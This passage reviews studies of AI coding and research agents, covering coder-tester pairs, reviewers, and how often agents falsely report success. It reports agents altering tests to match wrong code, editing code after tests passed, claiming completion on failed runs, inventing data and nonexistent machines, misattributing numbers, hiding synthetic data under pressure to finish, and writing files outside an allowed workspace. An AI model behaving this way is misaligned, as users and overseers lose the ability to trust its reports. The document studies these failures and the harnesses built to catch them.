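Fable ranked first at writing correct code but eighth at writing tests. Its average test score combines 100% on six tasks with zero on five, including all three on bending plates. Luna got barely half of its implementations right but ranked third at writing tests. Coding and test scores measure different things, but the change in ranking supports having one agent write the code and another write the tests.

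Hamdi and colleagues then let six of the models run and revise their code before submitting it. They used two harnesses, each limited to two million tokens per trial. SimpleAgent, which they wrote for the study, lets the model run Python and submit. OpenHands is a general-purpose harness with files, a terminal and a browser. Across the 102 combinations of model and task, SimpleAgent increased the number of successful trials on 41 and reduced it on 12. OpenHands increased it on 31 and reduced it on 18, partly because 83 of its 510 trials reached the token or time limit. Kimi K3 solved one interface task in all five single-response trials, but with OpenHands it ran out of tokens every time.

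Running code did not always make the models more consistent. With SimpleAgent, Luna's Pass@3 rose from 70.6% to 80.6%, but its Pass^3 fell from 38.8% to 38.2%. The best Pass^3 for any single agent in a harness was 78.8%, from Claude Opus 5 with OpenHands, slightly below the 79.4% Fable reached without running code.

### How agents' own tests miss mistakes

The single agents submitted 926 programs, of which 249 were wrong. In every one of those 249 cases the agent had tested its program in some way. Hamdi and colleagues had three language models from different developers label what went wrong with the testing, and a fourth settle the 145 cases on which they disagreed. They found six kinds of failure:

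| Failure | Share of the 249 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests covered too few situations | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a vibration solver only on a cube lined up with the axes. The solver failed on a distorted mesh. |
| The agent relied on general properties | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 accepted a vibration solver because its stiffness matrix was symmetric and it handled rigid motions properly. It also failed on a distorted mesh. |
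| The test shared the code's mistake | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the same reading to calculate the expected results. Four of the five benchmark checks failed. |
| The agent changed the test to fit the code | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with a calculation that matched its wrong output. |
| The agent edited the code after testing it | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna changed a plasticity rule after its tests had passed. The new version gave a negative total for plastic strain, which can only accumulate. |
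| The tolerance was too loose | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the expected displacement, so an answer of zero would have passed. |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a case can have several labels, and 137 cases had both of the first two. Nobody labelled the successful runs, and the agents in those runs may have tested just as narrowly, so the shares do not measure how much each weakness raises the risk of failure.

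Three of these failures depend on one agent controlling both the code and the tests. A separate tester has no reason to change a test to fit the code, and if it must approve the final version, the coder can't make a late edit unchecked. It would also catch Kimi's misreading, unless it misread the specification in the same way. A separate tester helps with the two most common failures only if it is more thorough than the coder, because a second agent can test just as narrowly as the first.

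### A coder and a tester

These findings led Hamdi and colleagues to split SimpleAgent into two agents. Both receive the task specification, but they keep separate conversations. The coder can run its code up to three times before it has to hand over a candidate. The tester receives the candidate in compiled form, so it can call the function with any input but can't read the source code. It writes tests from the specification, keeps them from one candidate to the next, and can add, rewrite or remove them. The coder receives written comments and the names of the failed tests, but not the tests themselves. Only the tester can approve the submission, and every test has to pass first.

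One run shows the process at its best. Fable wrote a program to compute how a block of rubber-like material deforms, with no helper functions supplied, and GPT-6 Astra tested it. Fable's first program reproduced a known uniform deformation to within about $1.4 \times 10^{-11}$, but when Astra tried other loads and meshes, 7 of its 15 tests failed.

The first mistake was in the tangent, the matrix of derivatives the solver uses to correct its guess at each step. Four failures remained after the fix. Astra then shifted the whole boundary by the same amount. The interior should have moved with it, but the point in the middle ended up in the wrong place. Fable traced this to a wrong derivative in the functions that interpolate the displacement within each element. Fable's third program passed all 27 tests Astra had accumulated, and then the benchmark's own evaluation.

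The researchers ran the pair in both arrangements, with five trials on each of the 17 tasks:

| Setup | Correct trials (of 85) | Pass@3 | Pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, single response | 70 | 93.5% | 68.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, single response | 74 | 93.5% | 79.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 with SimpleAgent | 73 | 96.5% | 77.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 with OpenHands | 72 | 91.2% | 78.8% |
| Fable codes, Astra tests | 75 | 91.8% | 84.7% |
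| Astra codes, Fable tests | 79 | 97.6% | 88.8% |

The last row has the best scores in the study. But neither Fable nor Astra worked alone in a harness, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of a tester from the benefit of running code. With both, Astra gained nine correct trials and Fable, the stronger coder, gained only one. Kimi K3 also gained nine (from 53 to 62) from using SimpleAgent without a second agent. The lead of 88.8% over Fable's 79.4% amounts to less than two of the 17 equally weighted tasks.

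Spending also differed between the systems. The pair had the same limit of two million tokens per trial, but Hamdi and colleagues did not match how much each system used. The 85 trials with Astra as coder cost $65.72, compared with $38.54 for Opus 5 with SimpleAgent and $74.15 for Opus 5 with OpenHands. Fable and Astra cost about twice as much per token as Opus 5, so the pair may not have used more computation than Opus 5 with SimpleAgent, even though it cost more. The researchers call the comparison exploratory and recommend repeating it with equal budgets. Mixed comparisons like this are common. *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), a review of 146 papers on coding agents, found 115 experiments in which at least one comparison changed both the model and the harness.

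Testers approved all 170 of the pairs' submissions, but 16 (9.4%) were wrong. Opus 5 working alone got 19 of 164 wrong (11.6%). Fifteen of the pairs' 16 mistakes were on two tasks involving the Specht triangle, a complicated finite element for modeling how plates bend. On the other 15 tasks, the pairs were right in 149 of 150 trials. This fits both sides of the argument, because the pairs were almost perfect on tasks that at least one of the models could usually solve, but the testers approved wrong answers where both models were weak.

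Agents whose tests catch planted faults may still miss the mistakes agents make themselves. In the earlier comparison, all the tests Fable and Astra wrote for the task of writing the Specht functions accepted the reference program and rejected the planted faults. But as testers in the pairs, they approved wrong programs for the same task in eight of ten trials. Ning and colleagues found the same gap between planted faults and agents' own mistakes.

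### Reviewers that mostly agree

Earlier teams of agents show how a checker can fail to add anything. In *Collaboration Dynamics and Reliability Challenges of Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Tian and Zhang (2024) compared seven combinations of roles on four finite-element tasks, running each combination 40 times on each task, for 1,120 runs in all. A coder wrote the program, an executor ran it, a critic reviewed it, and a "rebuttal" agent had instructions to think differently from the critic. Some teams had a second, identical critic. All the agents used GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model far weaker than current ones, so the success rates are out of date, but the ways the reviewing failed are still of interest.

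On the second task, shearing a square plate, the coder and executor produced code that ran in all 40 trials but never solved the task. Adding a critic raised the number of successes to 6, and with two critics there were 4. Tian and Zhang attribute the drop to redundant reviewers who agree too early, and they describe exchanges in which the executor reported that the code ran and both critics approved it. But a difference of two trials in 40 could easily be chance, so it is safer to conclude that the second critic added computation without visible benefit.

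The rebuttal agent endorsed the critic in 39 of 43 interventions on the first task. It agreed in 14 of the 16 cases where the critic was wrong. This is partly because it was also instructed to reach "a common solution" with the critic. On the second task, all five of its substantive suggestions came just after the executor had reported an error. The team with that agent had the best result on the task, 10 successes in 40, so even a reviewer that usually agreed could help when it had a specific error to work on.

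None of the seven teams got the physics right on the two hardest tasks, which involved a plate with a hole. A few runs produced convincing pictures, but the code had the wrong relation between stress $\sigma$ and strain $\varepsilon$. For a thin plate with stiffness $E$ and Poisson's ratio $\nu$, the correct relation and one that the agents wrote are

$$\sigma = \frac{E}{1-\nu^2}\big[(1-\nu)\,\varepsilon + \nu\,\mathrm{tr}(\varepsilon)\,I\big], \qquad \sigma_{\text{agents}} = \frac{2E\nu}{1-\nu^2}\,\varepsilon + \frac{E}{1+\nu}\,\mathrm{tr}(\varepsilon)\,I.$$

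Here $\mathrm{tr}(\varepsilon)$ is the sum of the two stretching strains and $I$ is the identity matrix. With the task's value of $\nu = 0.3$, the agents' version gives a shear stress 14% too low for the same strain and makes the trace term more than twice as large as it should be. No critic noticed the error in any run. Comparing the relation with a textbook would have revealed it, but nobody had assigned that check to any agent.

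### What a reviewer adds to a second attempt

Cheng, Zhang and He (2025), in *Re4*, built a team with a consultant that expands the problem and proposes methods, a programmer that writes the solver, and a reviewer that examines the code and its output. The programmer then revises its work twice. The reviewer has no reference solution for the differential equations, as would be the case with a new problem. On six standard equations, review and revision raised the share of programs that ran without crashing or returning undefined numbers:

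| Programmer | First program | After two revisions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 66% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 84% |

GPT-4.1-mini was the reviewer in every case, so it reviewed code from the same model in the second row and from different models in the other two. The gains were 21 points with the same model and 23 and 24 points with different ones, so using a different model made little difference on this measure. However, the measure is lenient because it counts programs that run, even if their results are wrong. Misreadings shared by the coding agent and the reviewer are most harmful in those programs.

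Accuracy also improved in most cases. For an unsteady flow through a channel, DeepSeek-R1's average error fell from 24% to 9% and then to 2%. One of its programs had wrapped around the edge of the grid when taking differences between neighbouring points, so points at the inlet used values from the outlet. This mistake doesn't cause a crash. The revised programs used one-sided formulas at the edges. These averages exclude programs that failed, so they partly reflect which programs ran at each stage. On a shock-tube problem, the average error rose slightly between the first and second revision for all three programmers.

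The hardest task was to compute flow past a cylinder using a demanding method that the researchers prescribed. GPT-5-mini never produced a working program alone. It succeeded in 9% of runs with the consultant's plan, 45% after one review, and 55% after two. But the programmer might also have improved if it had only received the error messages and tried twice more, which Cheng and colleagues did not test. The same doubt applies to the Judge Agent, whose rejections also gave the system further attempts.

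*Scalability of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Scientific Code Generation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a pair of agents in which one wrote scientific code and the other criticised it over several rounds. With DeepSeek-V3 in both roles, the pair outperformed DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, on the same computing budget. More complicated teams brought no significant further gain. This is good evidence for using a single critic and against using large teams, although the models are old and the study compared the pair with a different model rather than with DeepSeek-V3 working alone on the same budget.

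### The same model or a different one

Song compared reviewers on 30 documents written by Claude Opus 4.6 (ten code modules, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Over 900 review sessions, Opus 4.6 and three other models searched for the errors. On a measure that combines errors found with false alarms, Opus 4.6 scored 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the conversation where it had written the document. The difference was not significant, so starting a fresh session did little by itself.

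Combining reviewers worked better. Two reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one by the same model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Two sessions with the same model also overlapped more in what they found (52%) than two sessions with different models (37% to 46%). However, the mixed pair did not significantly outperform two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than a different model. A cheaper outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than the same-model reviewer.

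Song, the sole author, describes the data's weaknesses in detail. The same-model sessions have no raw output on file, and one run was suspect enough to exclude. Only a third of the documents were code, and none of the reviewers' tasks involved running a simulation.

### When nobody checks the whole program

A team can review every part of a program and still get the whole wrong. For example, one coder might give the bar's length in centimetres while another gives its diffusivity in square metres per second. Each module would pass its own review, but the assembled program would produce the wrong temperature.

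*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) studied this problem outside scientific computing. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model, and repeated the comparison with five models. In the main task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. The researchers measured the share of cases each program caught.

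With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and one to five points with the remaining two. The researchers tried giving each coder its own reviewer, having coders review one another, and having the manager review everything. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when the researchers instructed reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system.

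Teams did better when one coder was responsible for the whole program, with authority to change any file, and the manager wrote down the safety requirements first. Averaged over the models, this combination raised the share of cases caught by 32 points compared with the ordinary team. The responsible coder alone raised it by 26 points, and the written requirements alone by 15.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. They recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harmful results and tried to fix them. After they adjusted for these three behaviours, the average gap between single agents and teams fell from 24 points to 4. The explanation is plausible but not settled, because the language model that labelled the behaviours could see the outcome of each run,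 which may have influenced its labels. In a second task, recommending news articles, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

The sepsis task also involved a choice between two goals, whereas a numerical result is either right or wrong. Still, the tester in the FEM-Bench pairs had the two features that helped in the sepsis task. It tested the complete function, and nothing could be released without its approval. The reviewers that failed in the sepsis task each approved only one part.

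### Better checkers

Much of the evidence against checkers comes from old models, and checkers have improved quickly. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) introduces CRED, a benchmark of how well language models find errors in economics papers that evaluate public policies. Its main measure is recall, the share of the known errors that a checker finds. The first reasoning models found around 30%. About 18 months later, by February 2026, the best models found five in six, and in July OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%.

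That figure is for papers with a single known error, and recall falls when a paper contains several. Judging a checker also requires its precision, the share of its complaints that are justified, because a checker that objected to every sentence would have 100% recall. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had an expert help judge precision, but for an earlier model, Codex 5.5, which had the highest recall when they chose it. They also found the checkers' confidence scores too unreliable for deciding when a human can skip the review.

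Results from software engineering are much less favourable. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests from real projects, each request building on the code the agent had already written. When agents had to judge whether a finished implementation was correct, they were right 53% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. A reliable outside check was more useful, even when the agents learned only that verification had failed. When they got one chance at repair after each failure, the share of chains they completed rose from 51% to 59%.

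A checker that runs the code has an advantage over one that only reads about it. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a study led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall in which 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 papers, with code and data, over twelve weeks. The agents also reviewed one another's work and founded a journal. The journal's referees, who had only the text, raised the crucial objection to 11 of 16 flawed drafts. They raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, in which the authors acknowledged the limitation, so the objection did almost nothing to distinguish flawed drafts from corrected ones.

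Agents did better when they worked with the code and the data. While the referees were unavailable, the journal's editor read the code of three submissions and within 15 minutes found a mismatch between the code and the claims in each. One program looked up the answer key, and another replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them. The main conclusion did not hold up in 77 of the 156 cases where the referee had called the problem major, and in 24 of the 120 where the referee had called it minor.

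About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models, and Maier reports that agents from the same model families shared blind spots. Most of the papers were about small language models, where rerunning an experiment gives a clear answer. Rerunning a PDE solver reproduces its output even if it solves the wrong equation, so a checker also has to work out the correct answer independently.

### An experiment that would settle it

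No study so far varies one factor at a time. The FEM-Bench pairs combined new models with a tester, Re4 combined a reviewer with further attempts, and the different model Song used may also have been a better one.

A controlled experiment needs two models, A and B, of similar ability. Each model would work alone in a harness. The models would also work in pairs, with one agent coding and the other testing, in all four combinations of A and B. Every system would have the same tools and token budget, and would use any leftover tokens for more tests. Comparing the single agents with the same-model pairs would measure the value of separating the roles.

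To measure the value of using different models, let $S_{AB}$ be the success rate when A codes and B tests, and so on. Then calculate

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(S_{AB} + S_{BA} - S_{AA} - S_{BB}\big).$$

Each model appears once as coder and once as tester on both sides of the subtraction, so $D$ would be zero if success depended only on the coder's skill plus the tester's skill. A better tester alone therefore could not make $D$ positive. A positive $D$ would mean that pairs of different models catch mistakes that two copies of the same model share.

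The testers should also examine a fixed set of programs outside the live runs. Some would be correct, so that evaluators could count false alarms. Some would have seeded faults, including plausible misreadings of the request, such as a halved diffusivity or insulated ends in place of cold ones. The rest would contain mistakes that A and B had made. Evaluators could then measure $P(\text{approved} \mid \text{wrong})$ directly, with separate figures for mistakes made by the tester's own model and those made by the other model.

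If a tester cut the share of wrong submissions from 12% to 6%, about 360 independent runs of each system would give an 80% chance of detecting the drop. At 77 cents a run, the average for the FEM-Bench pair, running all six systems would cost about $1,700. Finding enough different problems would be harder than paying for the runs, because repeated runs on the same 17 tasks are not independent.

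## Whether an agent's report of success can be believed

In everyday use, often nobody checks an agent team's work, and the user has little to go on except the closing message, in which the team usually reports that the work is done. If the work is not done, or the result is wrong, that message is a false success report. It can be an honest mistake. For example, a team whose bar program uses half the requested diffusivity will see the result converge and its own tests pass, and will report success.

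### Two rates

Suppose a team of agents makes 100 runs, of which 60 are correct and 40 are flawed. The team reports success on all 60 correct runs and on 30 of the flawed ones.

| | Reported as a success | Reported as a failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Flawed | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The team reports success on 30 of its 40 flawed runs, or 75%. It reports 90 successes in total, so one in three of its success reports is wrong. A user deciding whether to believe a success report needs this second rate, while the first is more useful to a developer trying to get the team to report its failures.

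The two rates can move independently. Let $s$ be the share of runs that are correct, $a$ the share of correct runs reported as successes, and $b$ the share of flawed runs reported as successes. Then

$$P(\text{flawed} \mid \text{reported as a success}) = \frac{(1-s)\,b}{s\,a + (1-s)\,b}.$$

With $a = 100\%$ and $b = 75\%$ as above, if a team is right 95% of the time, about 4% of its reported successes are flawed. If a team is right 10% of the time, 87% of them are flawed, although it is just as likely to admit failure when it fails.

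### Failed runs that end with a claim of completion

The largest count comes from *FrontierChallenge* (Su, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of scientific workflows from the AI developer Apodex. Its 97 released tasks cover fields such as quantum chemistry, molecular dynamics and the analysis of laboratory data. Each task has fixed inputs and a list of required deliverables, such as code, tables, figures and a written report. Ten models each attempted all 97 tasks in Claude Code, for a total of 970 runs.

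Of these runs, 849 failed and 121 passed. Among the failed runs, 641 (75.5%) ended with a message containing words of completion, and only 13 ended with a message that work was still under way. Among the runs that passed, 109 (90.1%) ended with words of completion, so 85% of the 750 claims of completion came from failed runs.

To pass, a run had to satisfy essentially every item in the task's scoring guide, so a good analysis with one missing item counted as a failure, and the 85% does not measure how often the numbers were wrong. In electrochemistry, the best configuration averaged 94.9 points out of 100 without passing a single task. Su and colleagues also identified claims of success by their wording, so a message that all files are complete but one result looks doubtful would presumably count as a claim. Such wording was somewhat more common in higher-scoring runs. It appeared in 61.2%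 of runs that scored below 50, and in more than 78% of failed runs in each higher band.

*CURA* (2026) studied agents that operate desktop software for non-scientific tasks. One agent failed 71 of 361 tasks and ended 64 of those failures (90%) by claiming completion. If it also claimed completion in all 290 successful runs, 18% of its claims were false. It misreported a larger share of its failures than the agents in *FrontierChallenge* did, but its claims were far more reliable because it failed less often. A much smaller model in *CURA* reached the 100-step limit in 147 runs, while stronger agents tended to stop early and claim success. The share of failures that agents misreport may therefore rise as they improve.

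Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, cite the *FrontierChallenge* count but warn that almost all such results come from models that newer ones have replaced. They list scores of 10% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 65% for GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench Science, a different set of research workflows. If a model succeeded 65% of the time and otherwise claimed completion as often as the models in *FrontierChallenge*, 31% of its claims would be flawed. This figure is a projection, and newer models may also describe their failures differently.

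The most extreme figures come from *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025), which tested agents on only eight machine-learning tasks. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model. Agents whose only safeguard was prompts to reflect on and criticise their own work claimed success on all eight tasks, and Chen could verify none of the claims. A claim counted as verified if there was a logged run with the status "finished" and the required files. Logging was optional for these agents, so the eight claims lacked evidence but weren't necessarily wrong.

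### Error, simplification, selection and invention

A false report can come about in quite different ways, and the check that exposes one may miss another:

| What happened | Example with the metal bar | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The program uses half the requested diffusivity, and the team believes the result. | Comparing the code with the request |
| Silent simplification | The user asks for a conductivity that varies along the bar. The team uses its average and doesn't mention it. | Comparing the method in the code with the one in the report |
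| Favourable metric | The team reports the error only near the cold ends, where it is close to zero. | Scoring the result with a measure fixed in advance |
| Invented data | The solver crashes, and a script writes a plausible curve to the output file. | Running the solver again from a clean copy |

*PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could reproduce calculations from 30 published physics papers that experts had already reproduced. The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 92% for following the instructions and 78% for understanding the method, but 21% for the accuracy of its data. No agent scored above 90% on all four of the benchmark's measures on any task. Someone who checked only that the files were there and the method sounded right would have thought most of the submissions were good.

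The most common cause was ordinary error. In one task, an agent left out the step that puts frequencies in the right order before an inverse Fourier transform. This shifted the laser pulse by 500 femtoseconds, outside the output window, so the output was almost all zeros. The program ran without an error message. Qiu and colleagues found that agents almost never traced such an anomaly back to its cause.

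Simplification was harder to spot. One task required a nuclear-structure calculation in which the particles and the field they move in determine each other. The agent instead solved for single particles in a fixed field. The nuclear radii and total binding energies were still reasonably accurate, so a reader who checked only the radii would have accepted the result. But the energies of individual particles were off by 6 to 14 MeV, and the tolerance was 0.5 MeV.

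*From FAIR to AWARE* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case from hydrology. An agent analysed the water balance of large river basins without weighting each grid cell by how much of it is land. Its polished figure was within a few per cent of the reference. The agent had the description of the data and its script located the cell areas, so the omission could be a shortcut or an oversight, and the output would look the same in both cases.

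Evidence is mixed on whether agents selectively report favourable results. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues recount a 2026 evaluation in which agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset and barely disclosed it. Most of the claimed improvement disappeared after the evaluator removed the selection. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) tested seven models in three scenarios designed to elicit an emphasis on only flattering metrics, and none of the models did this in any scenario. Three scenarios are few, and the models may have learned to recognise this familiar kind of misconduct.

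Invented data is the most alarming cause of false reports of success, but probably not the most common. *OSWorld-Science* (2026) assigned a primary cause to each of 91 failed runs in which agents operated the fluid-flow program OpenFOAM. In four, the agent delivered data from a substitute for the simulation. In other runs, agents ran several checks on a solution but never compared the outcome with the tolerance. Qiu and colleagues saw invented output in several tasks but give no count. In one task, values that should have come from a quantum many-body simulation came from exponential curves with decay constants typed into the script, and some were wrong by orders of magnitude.

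One case in *SciIntegrity-Bench* shows how convincing an invented result can look. Claude 4.6 Sonnet was given a file that should have held machine-sensor readings but contained only column headings. It reported loading 2,400 rows, gave an average bearing temperature of 62.3 °C, named several machines that did not exist and drew up a maintenance schedule for them.

### Real numbers from the wrong run

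An agent's paper can report a number that exists in the agent's files but belongs to a different experiment, metric or run, and a quick check is likely to miss this. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) studied papers that agents had written for *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark of open research problems on which only 21 of 135 submissions passed an integrity review. Annotators checked 256 numbers from 18 of the papers against the agents' files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers had been misattributed in this way.

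In the bar example, the error at the midpoint is about 1.2% with ten intervals and 0.08% with forty. If a report gives 0.08% as the error for ten intervals, the number comes from a real run, but the actual ten-interval error is about fifteen times larger.

Searching the result files for each reported number is therefore a poor test. In this sample it accepted 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter checker that uses no language model. It compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels attached to the same value in those files, such as column headings and file names. It then repeats the comparison with ten slightly different values and certifies the number only if the reported value matches better than all ten.

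One paper reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749, and the checker found 0.87487 in a result file under almost the same name. Another reported a score of 0.1000, which appears 24 times in the agent's files. The best match was a configuration setting, so the checker did not certify the score. The annotators agreed that the number came from the wrong source.

Annotators could trace 78 of the 85 numbers the checker certified (92%) to the right result. But the checker certified only about a quarter of all numbers. Annotators could also trace 57% of the uncertified numbers in one sample and 72% in the other. Certification is therefore a good reason to trust a number, but a person needs to check the uncertified ones, even though each is more likely right than wrong.

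### Causes

The best evidence about causes comes from an experiment within *SciIntegrity-Bench*. The benchmark has 33 scenarios that no agent can complete honestly, because data are missing, a required tool is unavailable or the evidence is too weak for the conclusion, so the right response is to stop and explain. Human annotators found explicit misconduct in 36 of 231 runs (15.6%) across seven models. The share was 34.2% when less serious flaws were included. These rates come from deliberate traps, so they don't predict how often an agent would do the same in ordinary work.

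Yang and colleagues tested the three scenarios with missing data under two versions of the general instructions. One version forbade the agent to stop, ask for clarification or report failure, and the other left out those prohibitions. Each of the seven models ran each scenario three times with each version.

| | With pressure to finish | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task with synthetic data | 36 of 63 (57.1%) | 35 of 63 (55.6%) |
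| Did so without disclosing it | 13 of 63 (20.6%) | 2 of 63 (3.2%) |

The pressure hardly affected whether agents made up data, but it had a large effect on whether they admitted it. The 63 runs in each column repeat 21 combinations of model and scenario, so they are weaker evidence than 63 independent runs. Still, the gap appeared in all three rounds. (Elsewhere the paper has every model generating data in all three scenarios, which these counts contradict.)

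Yang and colleagues think the rate of invention didn't change because models learn in training to prefer completing tasks. That is plausible, but they varied only the prompt, so the experiment doesn't test it. A more defensible conclusion is that an instruction never to report failure produces false success reports, so an evaluator who gives that instruction is partly measuring its effect.

Disclosing a limitation does not correct the result either. Agents in the study often described a limitation in a separate section but left the main findings and recommendations unchanged.

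In *PRBench*, fabricated results tended to follow a technical failure. The agent wrote a plausible simulation that crashed, failed to converge or ran too slowly. Instead of finding the cause, the agent produced the required files from a simplified formula or hand-typed values, even though the task instructions forbade this. Qiu and colleagues suggest that agents lose track of early instructions during long runs, though they did not test this separately.

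If false reports of success often start with failed code, giving agents code that works should help, because they would have fewer failures to misreport. Kuznetsov and colleagues cite a test in which the same models solved about 5% of hydrology tasks on the first attempt when they wrote their own code, and 82% when they used a catalogue of validated tools. The test had only seven tasks, and it measured correctness, not whether the agents reported their results honestly.

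### Taking the score out of the agent's hands

Islam, Wadekar and Zhou (2026), in *gwBenchmarks*, propose that an agent should never supply its own score. In their benchmark, agents build models for gravitational-wave astronomy, and evaluation has three stages:

1. Integrity. Check that the submission is complete, follows the rules and contains a real model instead of placeholder values.
2. Outcome. Run the submitted model on the complete validation set and score it with a fixed measure, using code the agent cannot change.
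3. Diagnosis. Search the saved code, scorecards, reports and change logs for evidence of what went wrong.

The reference data for the eight tasks come from simulations and catalogues that represent more than 500 million core-hours of computing:

| Task | What the agent had to produce | Best median result that followed the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Waveform | a fast approximation to simulated signals from merging black holes | mismatch of 0.080 |
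| Remnant | a prediction of the merged black hole's recoil speed | error of 0.00039 |
| Dynamics | a model of eccentric orbits of spinning black holes | error of 0.0067 |
| Ringdown | the frequencies at which the merged black hole vibrates | error of about $10^{-12}$ |
| Validity | a prediction of where an existing approximation is inaccurate | error of 0.20 |
| Analytic | an explicit formula for the signal | mismatch of 0.042 |
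| Template bank | a small set of signals that covers a search | relative efficiency of 0.43 |
| New physics | a signal that includes a recent theoretical correction | mismatch of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ |

The results ranged from excellent to unusable. The ringdown models were far more accurate than the required one part in a million, but the best waveform model was about 30 times worse than its target. A lower score is better on every task except the template bank.

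Of the 15 combinations of model and harness, two failed the integrity stage. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed files outside its permitted workspace, and Hy3 Preview Free delivered placeholders. Among the other 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted stub programs with typed-in error figures on four tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tested its waveform model on only 20 samples, and GPT-5.4 Mini on only 64, instead of the whole validation set. Several agents used a simpler error measure than the prescribed one. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest error on the analytic task, but it used a learned representation that the rules prohibited.

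Islam and colleagues sensibly treat these failures differently. If an agent tested a sound model on too few samples, they discard its score, run the model on all the data and record the result. If the submission contains no real model, there is nothing to score. It is often impossible to tell from the records alone why an agent used a simpler measure, but the reason no longer affects the ranking when a separate evaluator does the scoring.

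Evaluators should extend the integrity stage by comparing submissions with one another, in case agents had access to the same earlier work. GPT-5.5 High and GPT-5.3 Codex have the same median error to four digits on four of the eight tasks, including the waveform task. Identical interpolation methods explain the agreement between agents on ringdown, but two independently built models of an eight-parameter signal should almost never agree so closely.

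Scores on complete data can still overstate how well a model performs, because the agents could use the validation set during development. The rules required at least 20 approaches per task, and an agent that tries 20 models and keeps the one that does best on the validation set will get a score that is somewhat too good. Testing the chosen model on data the agent has never seen would remove this advantage.

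Diagnosis is the least settled stage. After the runs, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each wrote a set of scripts to search the records for problems. The first set produced 104 findings and the second 130, but the counts differed more within categories. The first set had 34 findings about evaluation and 10 about physics, while the second had 78 and 1. Islam and colleagues point out that the two sets check for different problems, so neither total is a failure rate. They also searched the agents' change logs for 21 phrases that would indicate a negative result. They found none of these phrases for nine of the 13 scored agents, even though some of the logs ran to thousands of words.

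### Tying each number to a run

A separate evaluator works when someone has reference data. For a new problem there may be none, but an evaluator can still establish whether the reported number came from the reported calculation. *Audit-Grade Harness for Agent-driven Scientific Computation Workflows*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a harness for this purpose with four parts:

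- The agent uses scientific software in sealed packages with fixed versions, so another person can run the same software later.
- Simulations run on cloud computers large enough for the intended resolution. An agent on a small machine might otherwise coarsen the grid to make the run fit.
- A permanent log records every action.
- A verifier starts without the first agent's conversation, and the user can choose a different model for it.

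The design responds to three failures seen in earlier work. An agent may read the documentation but not use it, generate synthetic data after an outside source returns an error, or substitute a simpler method without disclosing it. The harness has been used in three case studies, one of which reproduced a study of air flow and heat in a data centre at its published mesh resolution. The case studies show that the approach can work, but three are too few to establish how many false reports it prevents.

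With such a log, a report can tag each number with the run that produced it, the file it came from and its position in that file. Google Research's *Science One Framework* does something similar. It keeps the evaluator's raw output in a read-only record and tags every factual claim with the file that supports it, and a separate verifier checks each claim against its file. A tag on the misattributed error of 0.08% would expose the mistake, because it would lead to a run with forty intervals.

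The submitted program also has to be the one the agent tested. In the FEM-Bench runs, some agents edited their code after the tests had passed. The harness can detect such edits with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of a file changes. It hashes the program, input files and specification when the test runs and again at submission, and rejects the submission if any hash has changed. Running the submitted program from a clean copy then shows whether it produces the reported output. The harness has to do all this itself, because an agent that controls the log could falsify it.

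EviBound checks agents' reports of success with two gates. The first rejects a task before it runs if nobody has specified what would count as evidence of success, and the second queries the log after the run. With only the second gate, two of the eight tasks failed verification. With both, seven passed, the first gate blocked one malformed task, and running time rose by about 8.3%. A difference of two tasks out of eight is small, and Chen, the only author, also designed the tasks.

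*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026), on agents that write research reports, notes that records like these show what a system ran but not why a claim is correct. The bar program with half the diffusivity would pass every check in this part of the section, because the run exists, the number is in its output and the hashes agree. The records expose invention, misattribution and late edits, and make simplification easier to find. To catch honest errors, an evaluator still needs the checks against exact solutions, residuals and the request.

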